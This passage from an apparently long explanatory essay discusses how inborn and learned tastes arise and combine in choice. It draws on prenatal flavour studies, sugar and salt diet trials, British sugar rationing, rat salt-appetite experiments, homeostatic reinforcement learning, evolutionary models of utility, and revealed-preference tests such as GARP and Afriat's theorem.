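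At 32 weeks, the 34 fetuses in the kale group made "cry faces" about 0.71 times a minute, compared with 0.18 in the carrot group and 0.24 in a comparison group whose mothers took no capsule. "Laughter faces" were most common in the carrot group, at 0.48 a minute, compared with 0.05 in the kale group and 0.19 in the no-capsule group. Ustun and colleagues caution that a cry face doesn't necessarily mean the fetus is unhappy. They had no chemical measurements to confirm that the flavours had reached the amniotic fluid, and the comparison group's scans came from an archive. But these problems wouldn't easily explain the difference between carrot and kale, because the researchers randomly assigned women to those two groups.

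A fetus's reaction to one capsule is evidence that it can sense the flavour, but not that it has learned anything. Kale is bitter and carrot is fairly sweet, so the fetuses may have been making early versions of the faces that newborns make at bitter and sweet tastes. To find out whether babies remember such flavours, researchers have to test them after birth. Ustun and colleagues describe an experiment in which newborns up to four days old preferred the smell of anise if their mothers had eaten anise sweets during the last two weeks of pregnancy.

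*Prenatal and Postnatal Flavor Learning by Human Infants* (Mennella, Jagnow and Beauchamp, 2001) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned pregnant women who planned to breastfeed to three groups. One group drank 300 millilitres of carrot juice four days a week for three weeks late in pregnancy, then water while breastfeeding. Another drank water while pregnant and carrot juice while breastfeeding. The third drank water throughout. Once the babies had started solid food, at about five or six months, the researchers filmed them eating cereal made with water and cereal made with carrot juice.

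Babies who had tasted carrot in the womb or in breast milk made fewer negative faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain cereal. Babies in the water group showed no such difference. The amounts of cereal the babies ate did not differ reliably. The experiment is good evidence that babies can remember a flavour from before birth for several months, but it does not show that they will still like carrots as adults.

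### Other people and the burn of chilli

Children also learn what to eat by watching other people. In an experiment that Leann Birch published in 1980, 39 preschool children first ranked some vegetables. Birch then seated a child who preferred one vegetable, such as peas, with three or four children who preferred another, such as corn. At lunch over four days, the children chose between the two. The child usually picked their favourite on the first day, but by the fourth day tended to pick the vegetable that the others were choosing. Most of the children who switched also ranked that vegetable higher when Birch tested them later without the group, so they hadn't switched just to be polite.

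Chilli is a harder test of social learning because it hurts. Its burn comes from nerves that detect heat and pain, so it is not a taste in the narrow sense. Young children and most other mammals reject it. Even so, hundreds of millions of people eat it every day. In a 1980 paper, Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller examined how people come to like chilli, studying a village in the Mexican highlands and a group of American students. In the village, families gave children small amounts and gradually increased them, and most of the children came to like it.

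People who regularly eat chilli still feel the burn. Rozin and Schiller found that they were only slightly less sensitive to it than other people. These regular eaters had come to enjoy the sensation that had once put them off. This is a stronger change than learning to tolerate something unpleasant for the sake of a good meal, and some coffee drinkers might come to enjoy bitterness in the same way.

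Rozin and his colleagues fed rats chilli for months, in gradually increasing amounts, and the rats still preferred food without it. Exposure alone therefore can't fully explain why people come to like chilli. Rozin and Schiller suggested that company, praise and the way chilli livens up bland food may all help. They also proposed that people enjoy the burn partly because they know it is harmless, much as they enjoy a roller coaster. This would explain why few other animals come to like chilli, but it is hard to test because animals can't report what they believe about danger.

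### Getting used to less sugar or salt

Public health agencies often hope that people who eat fewer sweet foods will come to like sweetness less, which is a more general change than coming to like or dislike a particular food such as fava beans or chilli. *The Sweet Tooth Trial*, published by Cad, Mars and colleagues in November 2025, tested this idea in 180 Dutch adults. For six months the researchers supplied about half of each person's food. Sweet items, including fruit and artificially sweetened products, made up 7 per cent of this food in one group, 35 per cent in another and 80 per cent in a third. The researchers advertised the trial as a study of food colour, taste and texture, and only 17 people worked out its real purpose.

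Before, during and after the six months, participants tasted lemonade, custard and cake, each at five levels of sweetness, and rated them from 0 to 100. Half of the products, such as tamarind cake, had unfamiliar flavours, so that the ratings would reflect liking for sweetness and not just for foods people had been eating. The change in ratings over the six months did not differ between the three groups, however sweet the products were. The groups also chose similar proportions of sweet food at a buffet breakfast.

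The diets differed less than the researchers had planned. Sweet foods supplied 14 per cent of energy in the low-sweetness group, as planned, but only 27 per cent in the high-sweetness group, short of the planned 40 to 45. The trial is therefore good evidence that cutting sweet foods by nearly a third for half a year doesn't reduce an adult's liking for sweetness, but weaker evidence about the effect of eating far more of them. After the trial stopped supplying food, both groups went back to getting about 20 per cent of their energy from sweet foods.

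Eating less salt, by contrast, can lower the saltiness people prefer. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), young adults kept to a low-salt diet for five months. The saltiness they liked best in soup and crackers fell, while the preferences of people who ate as usual stayed the same. In a year-long trial, *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986), adults on low-salt diets added salt to cream soup until it tasted right. They brought it to 0.72 per cent salt at the start, but only 0.33 per cent by week 24. Most of the change came in the first three months, and it lasted until the end of the trial.

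People also seem to replace little of the salt that is cut from their food. *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (1987) describes 11 students who ate all their meals at a research centre for about three months. For most of that time, the kitchen cut the salt in their food from roughly eight grams a day to four. The students could add salt at the table, and did not know that researchers were weighing the shakers. They replaced less than a fifth of the salt the kitchen had removed.

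Some of the contrast with sugar may come from differences in study design. People on a low-salt diet know they are meant to get used to less salt, which could influence their ratings. They also eat less salty versions of ordinary foods, whereas the Dutch participants ate more or fewer sweet foods, all unaltered supermarket products, so any biscuits they ate were as sweet as usual. Perhaps people learn how salty soup should be by eating soup, and would learn to like less sweet biscuits only by eating them.

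An earlier trial counts against this explanation, though. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* (Prinz, 2023) describes how, for three months, Wise and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the calories that people got from sugar. Just as crackers tasted saltier to people on the low-salt diet, vanilla pudding and a raspberry drink began to taste sweeter to the people in this trial, but they still liked the same levels of sweetness.

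The findings for salt are not completely consistent. The review *Reducing Sodium in Foods* mentions studies that found no link between low-salt diets and preferences. Liem and Russell point out that the long trials cut salt by more than a fifth, so it is unclear whether smaller cuts would have the same effect. Still, if experience can shift either liking in adults, it is more likely to shift the liking for salt, because that liking appears only months after birth.

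### Born after sugar rationing

Britain rationed sugar and sweets from the Second World War until September 1953. Adults' average sugar consumption then rose from under 40 grams a day to more than 80. In *The Sweet Life*, Gertler and Gracner (2022) used this sudden change to study the effects of sugar early in life, comparing people born in the last few years of rationing with people conceived after it ended. Sweets were freely on sale for nearly all of both groups' childhoods, but the groups differed in how much sugar their mothers could get during pregnancy and in what they ate as infants and toddlers.

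The researchers used national surveys from between 2008 and 2016 to study adult diets. They estimated that people born just after rationing ended ate 22.4 per cent more free sugar, or about 11 grams more a day, than people born just before. Free sugar includes added sugar and the sugar in honey, syrups and fruit juice, but not the sugar in whole fruit. The two groups consumed about the same number of calories.

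The 11 grams is not a simple difference between averages. On average, the group born during rationing ate about 48 grams of free sugar a day and the group born afterwards ate about 51. Gertler and Gracner fitted a separate trend line by date of birth to each group, and calculated

effect of rationing's end = intake on the "after" line at the cutoff − intake on the "before" line at the cutoff

This is a reasonable way to separate a sudden change from a gradual one, such as a drift in eating habits from one year's babies to the next, but the answer depends on drawing the lines correctly. Meat, cheese and fats were also rationed until July 1954, so the later group escaped those limits too. But Gertler and Gracner found no sharp change in how much of these foods people ate, which makes sugar the more likely cause.

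In *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity* (2026), Gracner, Boone and colleagues used the end of rationing to study obesity. They gave each of 46,914 people in the UK Biobank a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on body mass. Among people who had never lived under rationing, those in the top two-thirds of scores were about three times as likely to be obese as those in the bottom third. For people who had lived under rationing from the womb until age two, the gap was 40 per cent smaller. Rationing that ended before birth did not significantly reduce obesity.

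This is a good example of a heritable risk that depends on the environment. But the researchers measured weight, waists and body fat, and did not run taste tests, so rationing may have reduced obesity without changing how much people liked sugar.

### Why early sugar might matter

The Dutch trial and the rationing studies may have produced different results because people learn how much sweetness they like when they are very young. Gertler and Gracner favour this explanation for the extra sugar. Julie Mennella has argued that the period for learning about flavours ends within a few months of birth, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Shaping flavor preference starts in the womb* (2012). That can't be true of all flavours, since Danish adults learned to like beans and Mexican children learn to like chilli. It might be true of sweetness, in which case the Dutch trial started at least 18 years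 too late.

There is little direct evidence for such a period. Prinz describes a review that included ten experiments on exposure to sweetness during pregnancy or the first six months of life. Three found that babies later ate more sweet food, and seven found no effect. Prinz works for the German Sugar Association, which presumably has an interest in showing that sweet foods don't create a sweet tooth. But Cad and colleagues cite a recent study that also found no link between babies' exposure to sweetness and their liking for it during the first year. Such a period also wouldn't explain why adults' preferences changed in the salt studies.

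The studies also measured different things. Cad and colleagues asked people how much they liked sweet foods, whereas Gertler and Gracner measured how much sugar people ate. The Dutch participants changed how much sweet food they ate for six months, but their liking for it did not change. People born after rationing may likewise eat more sugar without liking sweetness any more than their elders do. They got 18 per cent less of the natural sugar found in whole fruit and vegetables, and were more likely to eat no fruit on a given day. They seem partly to have swapped one kind of sweet food for another.

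If the difference is only a habit, though, something must have kept it going for fifty years, since the Dutch participants lost their new habits within months. Family meals don't obviously explain this, because children born in 1952 and 1955 might well have been siblings who ate the same food.

Early sugar may have affected people in other ways that later changed their diets. In a separate survey, Gertler and Gracner found that people born after rationing were about 9 percentage points less likely to have any higher education, and also less likely to have skilled jobs or above-average wealth. Education and income influence what people eat, so these differences, rather than a sweeter tooth, could explain the extra sugar in their diets. The obesity findings make it more plausible that early sugar has lasting effects on the body, some of which might influence appetite.

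Both results can be true, because liking sweetness is different from eating more sugar. But that difference doesn't explain why people born after rationing eat more sugar, and researchers can't use the surveys to separate early learning from the other effects of early diet. They might be able to do so by offering both groups, now aged between about 66 and 76, the Dutch custards and cakes at all five levels of sweetness. If those born after rationing liked the sweeter versions more, early learning would become a much better explanation. If the two groups gave the same ratings, the extra 11 grams of sugar would probably have little to do with how much they like sweetness.

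## How do inborn and learned values combine in a choice?

In the simplest account, inborn and learned values add up. Black coffee has a negative inborn value because it is bitter, and a learned value that grows as the drinker finds out what the caffeine does for her. She chooses coffee when the total is higher than the value of the alternative. This explains how people can come to choose a drink whose taste they still dislike, but not what happens when the body's needs change. Rats that have only ever found a taste disgusting can be drawn to a signal for it the first time they are short of salt.

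### The value of a cup of coffee

Suppose that the bitterness of coffee is worth −4 to our drinker at nineteen, that the lift from the caffeine is worth 6, and that water is worth 0. Before her first cup she doesn't expect any lift, so her learned prediction is 0. Each cup then surprises her by the difference between the lift she gets and the lift she predicted, and her prediction moves by a fixed share of that surprise. The share is called the learning rate. If it is 0.3,

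new prediction = old prediction + 0.3 × (6 − old prediction)

The first cup surprises her by 6, so her prediction rises by 1.8. The second surprises her by only 4.2, so it rises by a further 1.26. Each cup closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap, which means that after *n* cups

value of coffee = inborn response + learned prediction = −4 + 6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

| Cups drunk | Learned prediction | Value of coffee |
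|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | −2.20 |
| 2 | 3.06 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 3.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.83 | 1.83 |

Coffee becomes worth more than water after the fourth cup, and its value eventually settles at 2. The bitterness is still worth −4, but the lift she now expects outweighs it. With a learning rate of 0.1 she would need eleven cups instead of four, but coffee's value would still settle at 2. If the lift were worth only 3 to her, coffee would settle at −1 and she would keep preferring water however many cups she tried.

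If she always picked the more valuable drink, she would never have started drinking coffee, because water is worth more to her until the fourth cup. Something else has to get her through the first few cups. For instance, if the company of friends who drink coffee is worth 5, a cup with them is worth 1 in total at first, and by the fifth cup she no longer needs their company to choose coffee. A woman with the same biology but different friends might still be drinking water at thirty-five.

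### A sister who always liked it

Suppose our drinker has a sister who has liked the taste of coffee since her first sip, at a value of 2, and who gets nothing from caffeine. Once the drinker's habit has settled, both take coffee over anything worth less than 2 and turn it down for anything worth more, so we couldn't tell them apart by offering a longer menu. An inborn response of −1 with a lift worth 3 would also produce the same choices.

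If the two coffees taste the same, an unannounced switch to decaffeinated coffee would tell the sisters apart. The value of coffee to the sister stays at 2. The drinker expects a lift of 6 and gets none, so her prediction falls to 4.2 and the value of coffee to 0.2. A second decaffeinated cup lowers the value to −1.06, and on the third morning she chooses water. The switch has to be secret because a drinker who knew about it could give up coffee on the first morning, without any learning. A real habit of sixteen years would probably survive more than two disappointing cups, but unlike the sister's, it should weaken.

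Switching to decaffeinated coffee doesn't show whether a liking that remains after the switch is inborn. People who eat chilli often come to enjoy the burn itself. If our drinker's response to bitterness had likewise changed from −4 to 2, she would keep drinking decaffeinated coffee, just as her sister does. We could then tell the two apart only if someone had seen how she reacted to her first cup.

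### Addition in fruit flies

Some of the best evidence that brains do something like this addition comes from fruit fly larvae, which crawl towards most smells without any training. Researchers can strengthen this attraction by pairing a smell with sugar, or weaken it by pairing the smell with something bitter. *The impact of odor–reward memory on chemotaxis in larval Drosophila* concludes that inborn and learned values apparently add together and then control the same movements. As addition would predict, a larva may not avoid a smell it has learned to dislike if its inborn attraction to that smell is stronger, according to *Common microbehavioral "footprint" of two distinct classes of conditioned aversion*.

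But even in a larva, the learned value is added to the inborn one only in some circumstances. A larva that has learned to associate a smell with sugar stops acting on that memory when it is already on sugar, though its inborn attraction to the smell remains. This makes sense because the larva has no reason to search for food it has found. Learned aversion, by contrast, appears only when the punishment is present.

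Some inborn attractions may also be unaffected by learning. *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers* reports that, in adult flies, manipulating a neuron that carries learned information changed how other cells responded to some attractive smells but not to cider vinegar. This may be because vinegar is such a reliable sign of food that a fly would rarely gain by learning to avoid it.

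### The salt lever

A more serious problem for the additive model comes from an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who wrote the addiction review with Berridge.) They taught 12 rats that when a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a pulse of salt water was about to enter their mouths through an implanted tube. The water was 9 per cent salt, about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped when they tasted it. A second lever predicted sugar water and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

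The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that together create a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the salt lever came out with no salt water following it. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as they always had, so they weren't simply more excitable.

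The rats didn't taste the salt water while low on sodium until after this test, and they then responded as rats normally do to something pleasant. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the 9 per cent solution again.

Stored value can't explain this result. Suppose the salt water was worth −5. After 50 pairings, the lever's learned value would be almost exactly −5. Under the learning rule, seeing the lever without getting salt water could only move that value back towards 0, and it could rise above 0 only after the rat had tasted the salt water and enjoyed it. The rats should therefore have backed away from the lever at first and come to like it gradually, over several pleasant mouthfuls. A general increase in motivation can't explain the result either, because it would make the lever's value more negative,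 for example by doubling −5 to −10.

The rats must have remembered what the lever led to, which was a salty taste, as well as how unpleasant it had been. With that memory, a rat's brain can work out a new value for the lever from the state its body is in now. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which

current pull of the cue = stored value + log κ

κ (kappa) represents the state of the brain's motivation system. It equals 1 when the rat is in the same state as during learning, so its logarithm is 0 and the total doesn't change. When the rat is short of salt, κ grows, and the total can rise above zero. This reproduces the reversal, but κ has to apply only to cues for salt, because the lever that predicted nothing stayed unattractive. The formula doesn't include the memory of saltiness that would identify those cues.

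The experiment was small, and all the rats had also learned to approach the sugar lever, which may have made it easier for them to find another lever attractive. But earlier work supports the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted a bitter or sour solution mixed with salt. The first time they were short of salt, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour solution even when it contained no salt. Their need for salt and their memory of tasting it in the solution were enough to overcome an inborn dislike of bitterness.

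Rats do less well when they have to remember an action. In some earlier studies, rats that had learned an action to get salt didn't perform it more often when they first ran short of salt, but only after they tasted salt again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that having a distinctive cue in front of them makes the difference. If people are similar, the smell of coffee might tempt a tired woman more than the thought of it at home.

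### Value that depends on need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a more general account of how needs affect value. They start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring reward, and which engineers also use to train AI systems. They combine it with homeostasis, the way the body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a setpoint. The further the body is from its setpoints, the greater its "drive", and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

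reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the setpoint for salt is 10, a salty mouthful adds 2, and drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. For a rat already at 10, the mouthful raises drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4, a punishment. For a rat at 5, the same mouthful brings the level to 7 and cuts drive from 25 to 9, so the reward is 16.

Seeking these rewards also keeps the body stable, provided the animal gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. Let γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on each step relative to the one before. For any path that ends at the setpoint, Keramati and Gutkin prove that

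total weighted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total weighted drive along the way

The animal can't change its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by keeping drive as low as possible from then on. If γ were 1, the last term would vanish, and a quick return to the setpoint would earn the same total reward as a long, life-threatening detour, because the animal could make up later for any deviation now.

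The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain the salt lever, though. In that version, the animal learns a separate value for each combination of surroundings and bodily state, so a rat that had never been short of salt would have learned nothing about the lever in that state. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version in which the animal learns what each action will bring and calculates how far that would reduce its present drive. This version could produce an immediate reversal, but they didn't apply it to the experiment. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* later used the theory to simulate animals that approach or avoid salt depending on its concentration. Such simulations show that the mechanism would work, but not that brains use it.

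Recordings from rats at least fit the idea. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that tasting salt normally lowered the activity of dopamine cells, but in rats short of sodium it raised their activity to higher peaks than the researchers had seen with sugar.

Animals also respond to needs they don't have yet. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, but in one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, and the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin argue that Berridge's approach can't account for this, because the rats weren't cold when the cue appeared and so had no current need that could amplify the cue's value. Their own theory can, because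 it assigns more reward to a response that prevents a future temperature drop than to doing nothing.

For coffee, this means the 6 shouldn't be a constant. The lift might be worth 6 after a bad night and only 3 after a good one, which would bring coffee to −1 and make water the better choice. Addition still works on any given morning, as long as the amount added depends on how tired the drinker is. But unlike the rats, she has had coffee in both states many times, so she could have learned a separate value for each.

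This kind of theory probably works best for salt. Berthoud and colleagues report good evidence that animals regulate how much salt and protein they eat, weak evidence for carbohydrates, and little or none for fat. A single need for energy also doesn't explain why people who are full still want pudding. Rolls recalls recording from a cell in a monkey's hypothalamus that had stopped responding to a sweet taste because the monkey had eaten its fill. The cell responded strongly as soon as he showed the monkey a peanut. The monkey then ate other foods eagerly, so its appetite depended on what it had just eaten as well as on how much. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory doesn't yet cover rewards with no setpoint, such as company or novelty.

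### Why not just want children?

People plainly want things other than children, and they don't eat only because starving parents have few. Wanting nothing but children might seem simpler, since survival matters to natural selection only because it helps animals reproduce. But as Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, people had fewer children as incomes rose in modern times, though they could have afforded more.

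One difficulty with wanting only children is that nobody has enough of them to learn from, as Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and for option B the probabilities are the other way round. An animal that cares only about offspring tries each option once and sticks with the one that produced more, choosing at random if they tie. A wins outright 4/9 of the time and ties 4/9 of the time, so the animal settles on A with probability

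4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3

An animal that learns by experimenting makes the wrong choice a third of the time, while animals born with a preference for A never do. After the trials, animals with the inborn preference average 1.67 offspring, against 1.56 for the experimenters. If that gap persisted, they would have about twice as many descendants after ten generations. An inborn liking in effect gives each animal the benefit of its ancestors' experience.

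Robson compares this with a chess program. The program can't look ahead to the end of the game, so it gives each piece and position a score based on many earlier games, and tries to get a high score. Like a captured piece, food usually helps and is much easier to track than the final result.

Rayo and Robson argue that not every choice is inborn because conditions such as the location of food change too quickly for natural selection to keep up. An animal does best if it inherits a liking for food and learns where the food is. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, also from 2001, Robson shows that animals with suitable inborn likings can adapt to options they know nothing about by using a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities.

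Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion by considering animals that misjudge their situation. (This is Larry Samuelson, not Paul Samuelson, who is known for revealed preference.) They show that wanting only descendants would be the best design for an animal that understood perfectly how the world works. Because animals make mistakes, it is useful for them to take pleasure in eating as well.

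In one of their examples, an animal can eat or go without. If it goes without, it always has a one in three chance of surviving to reproduce. If it eats, its chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the danger, and the animal judges this perfectly. But its estimate of its chance if it goes without is a random number between 0 and 1. When the two options seem equally good to the animal, eating gives it a 1/2 chance on average, which is 1/6 better than going without. The animal would therefore do better with some extra liking for eating, and the best amount is a third of the value of survival. This raises its chance of success from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for an animal that knew everything.

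The strength of an inborn liking therefore depends on the mistakes an animal would otherwise make in close decisions, rather than measuring how much good the food does. If people fully understood the benefits of a vitamin, they would not need to enjoy the foods that contain it.

Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain why cashews are harder to resist in a bowl on the table than in the pantry. An animal may judge well whether a hunt is too dangerous but not whether it can safely leave food uneaten, since a famine could come after years of plenty. It can then help the animal to find passing up visible food unpleasant. The value of going without then depends on what food is in view, so a single fixed number for each option no longer describes what the animal chooses.

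These models show that tastes would have been useful, but not that they evolved for these reasons. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Still, the argument about small samples seems hard to avoid, since nobody could have worked out a good diet from the number of children they had.

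### Tastes in the wrong environment

An inborn liking is a rule of thumb that can go wrong when the environment changes. For example, saccharin is sweet but contains no energy. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, animals can't wait until they've digested a food to learn its benefit, so they estimate the benefit from the taste, and they overestimate it for saccharin.

To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward from very tasty food:

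reward = drive before − drive after + bonus

In the earlier example, with a setpoint of 10 and mouthfuls of 2, a bonus of 4 has the same effect as moving the setpoint to 11, so the animal goes on eating after it has had enough. Since the bonus is the same whether or not the animal is hungry, it works much like the inborn response in the coffee model. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the bonus to reproduce overeating, so reproducing it is not much evidence that they are right.

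Our drinker's dislike of bitterness misfires in the opposite direction, since it is a warning about poison and her coffee isn't poisonous. But she can find this out within a few cups, because the lift from the caffeine comes soon after the taste. Someone who eats too many sweets gets the pleasure at once and the tooth decay years later, too late for the same kind of learning to put them off.

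## What does consistent choice prove?

Economists test whether people choose consistently by studying what they buy as prices change, since someone who buys the same drink at the same price every morning has little chance to reveal a contradiction. If the purchases never contradict each other, a utility function can describe them all. This standard can be easy to meet. Children and monkeys often meet it, as do the averaged choices of a worm with 302 neurons, and on some tests most random choosers would pass.

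### Two weeks at the counter

Suppose our drinker also buys pastries and spends exactly £9 a week at the counter. In the first week a coffee costs £1 and a pastry £2, and in the second week the prices are swapped. Writing (5, 2) for five coffees and two pastries, four bundles she might buy cost:

| Bundle | Cost in week one | Cost in week two |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | £9 | £12 |
| (2, 5) | £12 | £9 |
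| (1, 4) | £9 | £6 |
| (4, 1) | £6 | £9 |

If she buys (5, 2) and then (2, 5), she doesn't contradict herself. Each week the other bundle would have cost £12, so she never turned down one for the other.

If a shopper buys (1, 4) in week one and (4, 1) in week two, no single ranking of the bundles can explain both choices, as long as she prefers more to less. In week one, she could have bought (4, 1) for £6 and spent the remaining £3 on three more coffees. She chose (1, 4) instead, so she must like it better than (4, 1). In week two, she could have bought (1, 4) for only £6 but chose (4, 1), so by the same reasoning she must like (4, 1) better.

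The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this check to any number of purchases. Let pₜ be the prices on occasion t, xₜ the bundle bought then, and pₜ·x what some bundle x would have cost at those prices. The buyer directly reveals that she prefers xₜ to x, or at least likes it as much, if

pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x

These comparisons can form chains. If she reveals a preference for one bundle over a second, and for the second over a third, she indirectly reveals a preference for the first over the third. Let xₜ R xₛ mean that a chain of any length leads from xₜ to xₛ. GARP then requires that

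if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ

In words, when she bought xₛ, no bundle that she had revealed to be at least as good can have been cheaper.

### Afriat's theorem

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace how economists arrived at this condition. Samuelson's 1938 axiom compared bundles only in pairs, and Hendrik Houthakker added the chains in 1950. Both assumed that an economist could see what a consumer would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the realistic case of a limited list of purchases. He proved that the following three statements are equivalent, so that if one is true of a list, they all are:

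- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some utility function *u* fits them, meaning that *u*(xₜ) ≥ *u*(x) whenever pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x.
- There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ × (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of purchases.

For every bundle, the utility function must rate some slightly different bundle higher. Without that condition, a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases. In the third statement, Uₜ is the utility of the bundle and λₜ is roughly the extra utility the buyer would have got from another pound.

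For the contradictory purchases, the third statement would require U₂ − U₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

For the consistent purchases, one function that works is

*u* = the smaller of (coffees + 2 × pastries) and (2 × coffees + pastries)

Both (5, 2) and (2, 5) score 9, and nothing else she could afford in either week scores higher. This function implies that she is indifferent between the two bundles. If we add 1 to the first bracket, (5, 2) scores 10 and (2, 5) still scores 9. The new function fits her purchases equally well, but it implies that she prefers the first week's bundle. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that many different preferences usually fit the same data, so economists can only put bounds on what the buyer prefers. More purchases generally narrow those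 bounds.

### How badly a buyer fails

One slip in a hundred purchases is enough to fail GARP, so economists also measure how serious the failure is. Afriat's efficiency index does this by making it harder to reveal a preference. A purchase now counts as revealing a preference for xₜ over x only if

e × pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x

where *e* is a number between 0 and 1. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. For (1, 4) and (4, 1) it is 2/3, because two-thirds of £9 is the £6 that the other bundle cost. This suggests that the drinker wasted up to a third of her money. If the other bundle had cost £8.90 each time, the index would have been 0.99, and few economists would worry about it.

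The money pump index measures how much a trader could make from her contradictions. In week one, the trader buys (4, 1) for £6 and swaps it for her (1, 4), which is worth £9. In week two, the trader makes the opposite swap. Each swap earns £3, so the trader gains £6, which is also a third of the £18 she spent. A third measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is based on the largest set of purchases that are consistent with one another.

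Failing a consistency test doesn't prove that someone chooses badly. Two sisters with consistent but different tastes could produce contradictions if they took turns shopping. A buyer's tastes might also have changed between purchases, or the records might be wrong. In a 1973 study of women buying goods at a psychiatric hospital's shop, between 5 and 50 per cent violated the axioms, depending on how the researchers allowed for recording errors.

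### Choices that vary by chance

Even a person whose tastes are stable may choose coffee on most mornings and hot chocolate on a few. A random utility model allows for this by splitting the utility of each option into a fixed part, V, and a part that varies by chance:

utility = V + noise

On each occasion, the person chooses whichever option has the higher total. In *Making sense of monkey business*, Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021) suggest thinking of the varying preferences as moods.

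The best-known version is the logit model, which assumes a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution for the noise, independent for each option. The probability of choosing coffee over hot chocolate is then

P(coffee) = exp(V of coffee) ÷ [exp(V of coffee) + exp(V of hot chocolate)]

If V is the same for both options, she chooses coffee half the time. If V is higher for coffee by 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. These probabilities depend on the difference in V relative to the noise, so doubling both leaves them unchanged. A person with strong but erratic preferences can therefore make the same choices equally often as someone with weak, steady ones.

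A person like this will sometimes contradict herself. Suppose coffee's V is 1 higher than hot chocolate's, which is 1 higher than tea's. If she chooses once between each pair of drinks, her three choices have about a 13 per cent chance of forming a cycle, such as coffee over hot chocolate, hot chocolate over tea, and tea over coffee. Her values of V never changed, so one such cycle doesn't prove that she has no stable ranking.

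Random utility models can still fail a test. Suppose a shopper faces two overlapping budgets, A and B. If in some mood she would spend budget B on something she could also afford under A, then in the same mood she must spend budget A on something she couldn't afford under B. Otherwise her choices in that mood would be inconsistent. So however much her moods vary, she can't choose something affordable under A when she has budget B more often than she chooses something unaffordable under B when she has budget A.

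### Children, students and Dutch adults

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave children and economics undergraduates in Oregon 11 pages, each listing three to seven combinations of crisps and fruit juice. Participants circled their favourite on each page. The researchers then picked one page and gave participants what they had circled on it, so it was worth choosing carefully. The combinations on each page came from a budget and a pair of prices, but the children didn't have to do any sums.

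For comparison, the researchers simulated random choosers who picked each combination as often as the real participants had. A violation here is any of the 11 choices that conflicts with at least one other.

| Group | Number | Average violations | With no violations | Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Aged about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
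| Random choosers | 10,000 | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Even the seven-year-olds did much better than chance, and the 11-year-olds did about as well as the undergraduates. Among the 11-year-olds, those who were better at maths did not have significantly fewer violations.

The working-paper version, *Garp for kids* by Berry, Harbaugh and Krause (2001), concludes that the ability to choose rationally is not innate but develops quickly. Improvement with age doesn't establish that the ability isn't innate. A liking for salt appears months after birth and may still be unlearned, and the same could be true of consistent choice. Seven-year-olds might also have chosen less consistently because they were less careful, or less sure how much they wanted a third bag of crisps.

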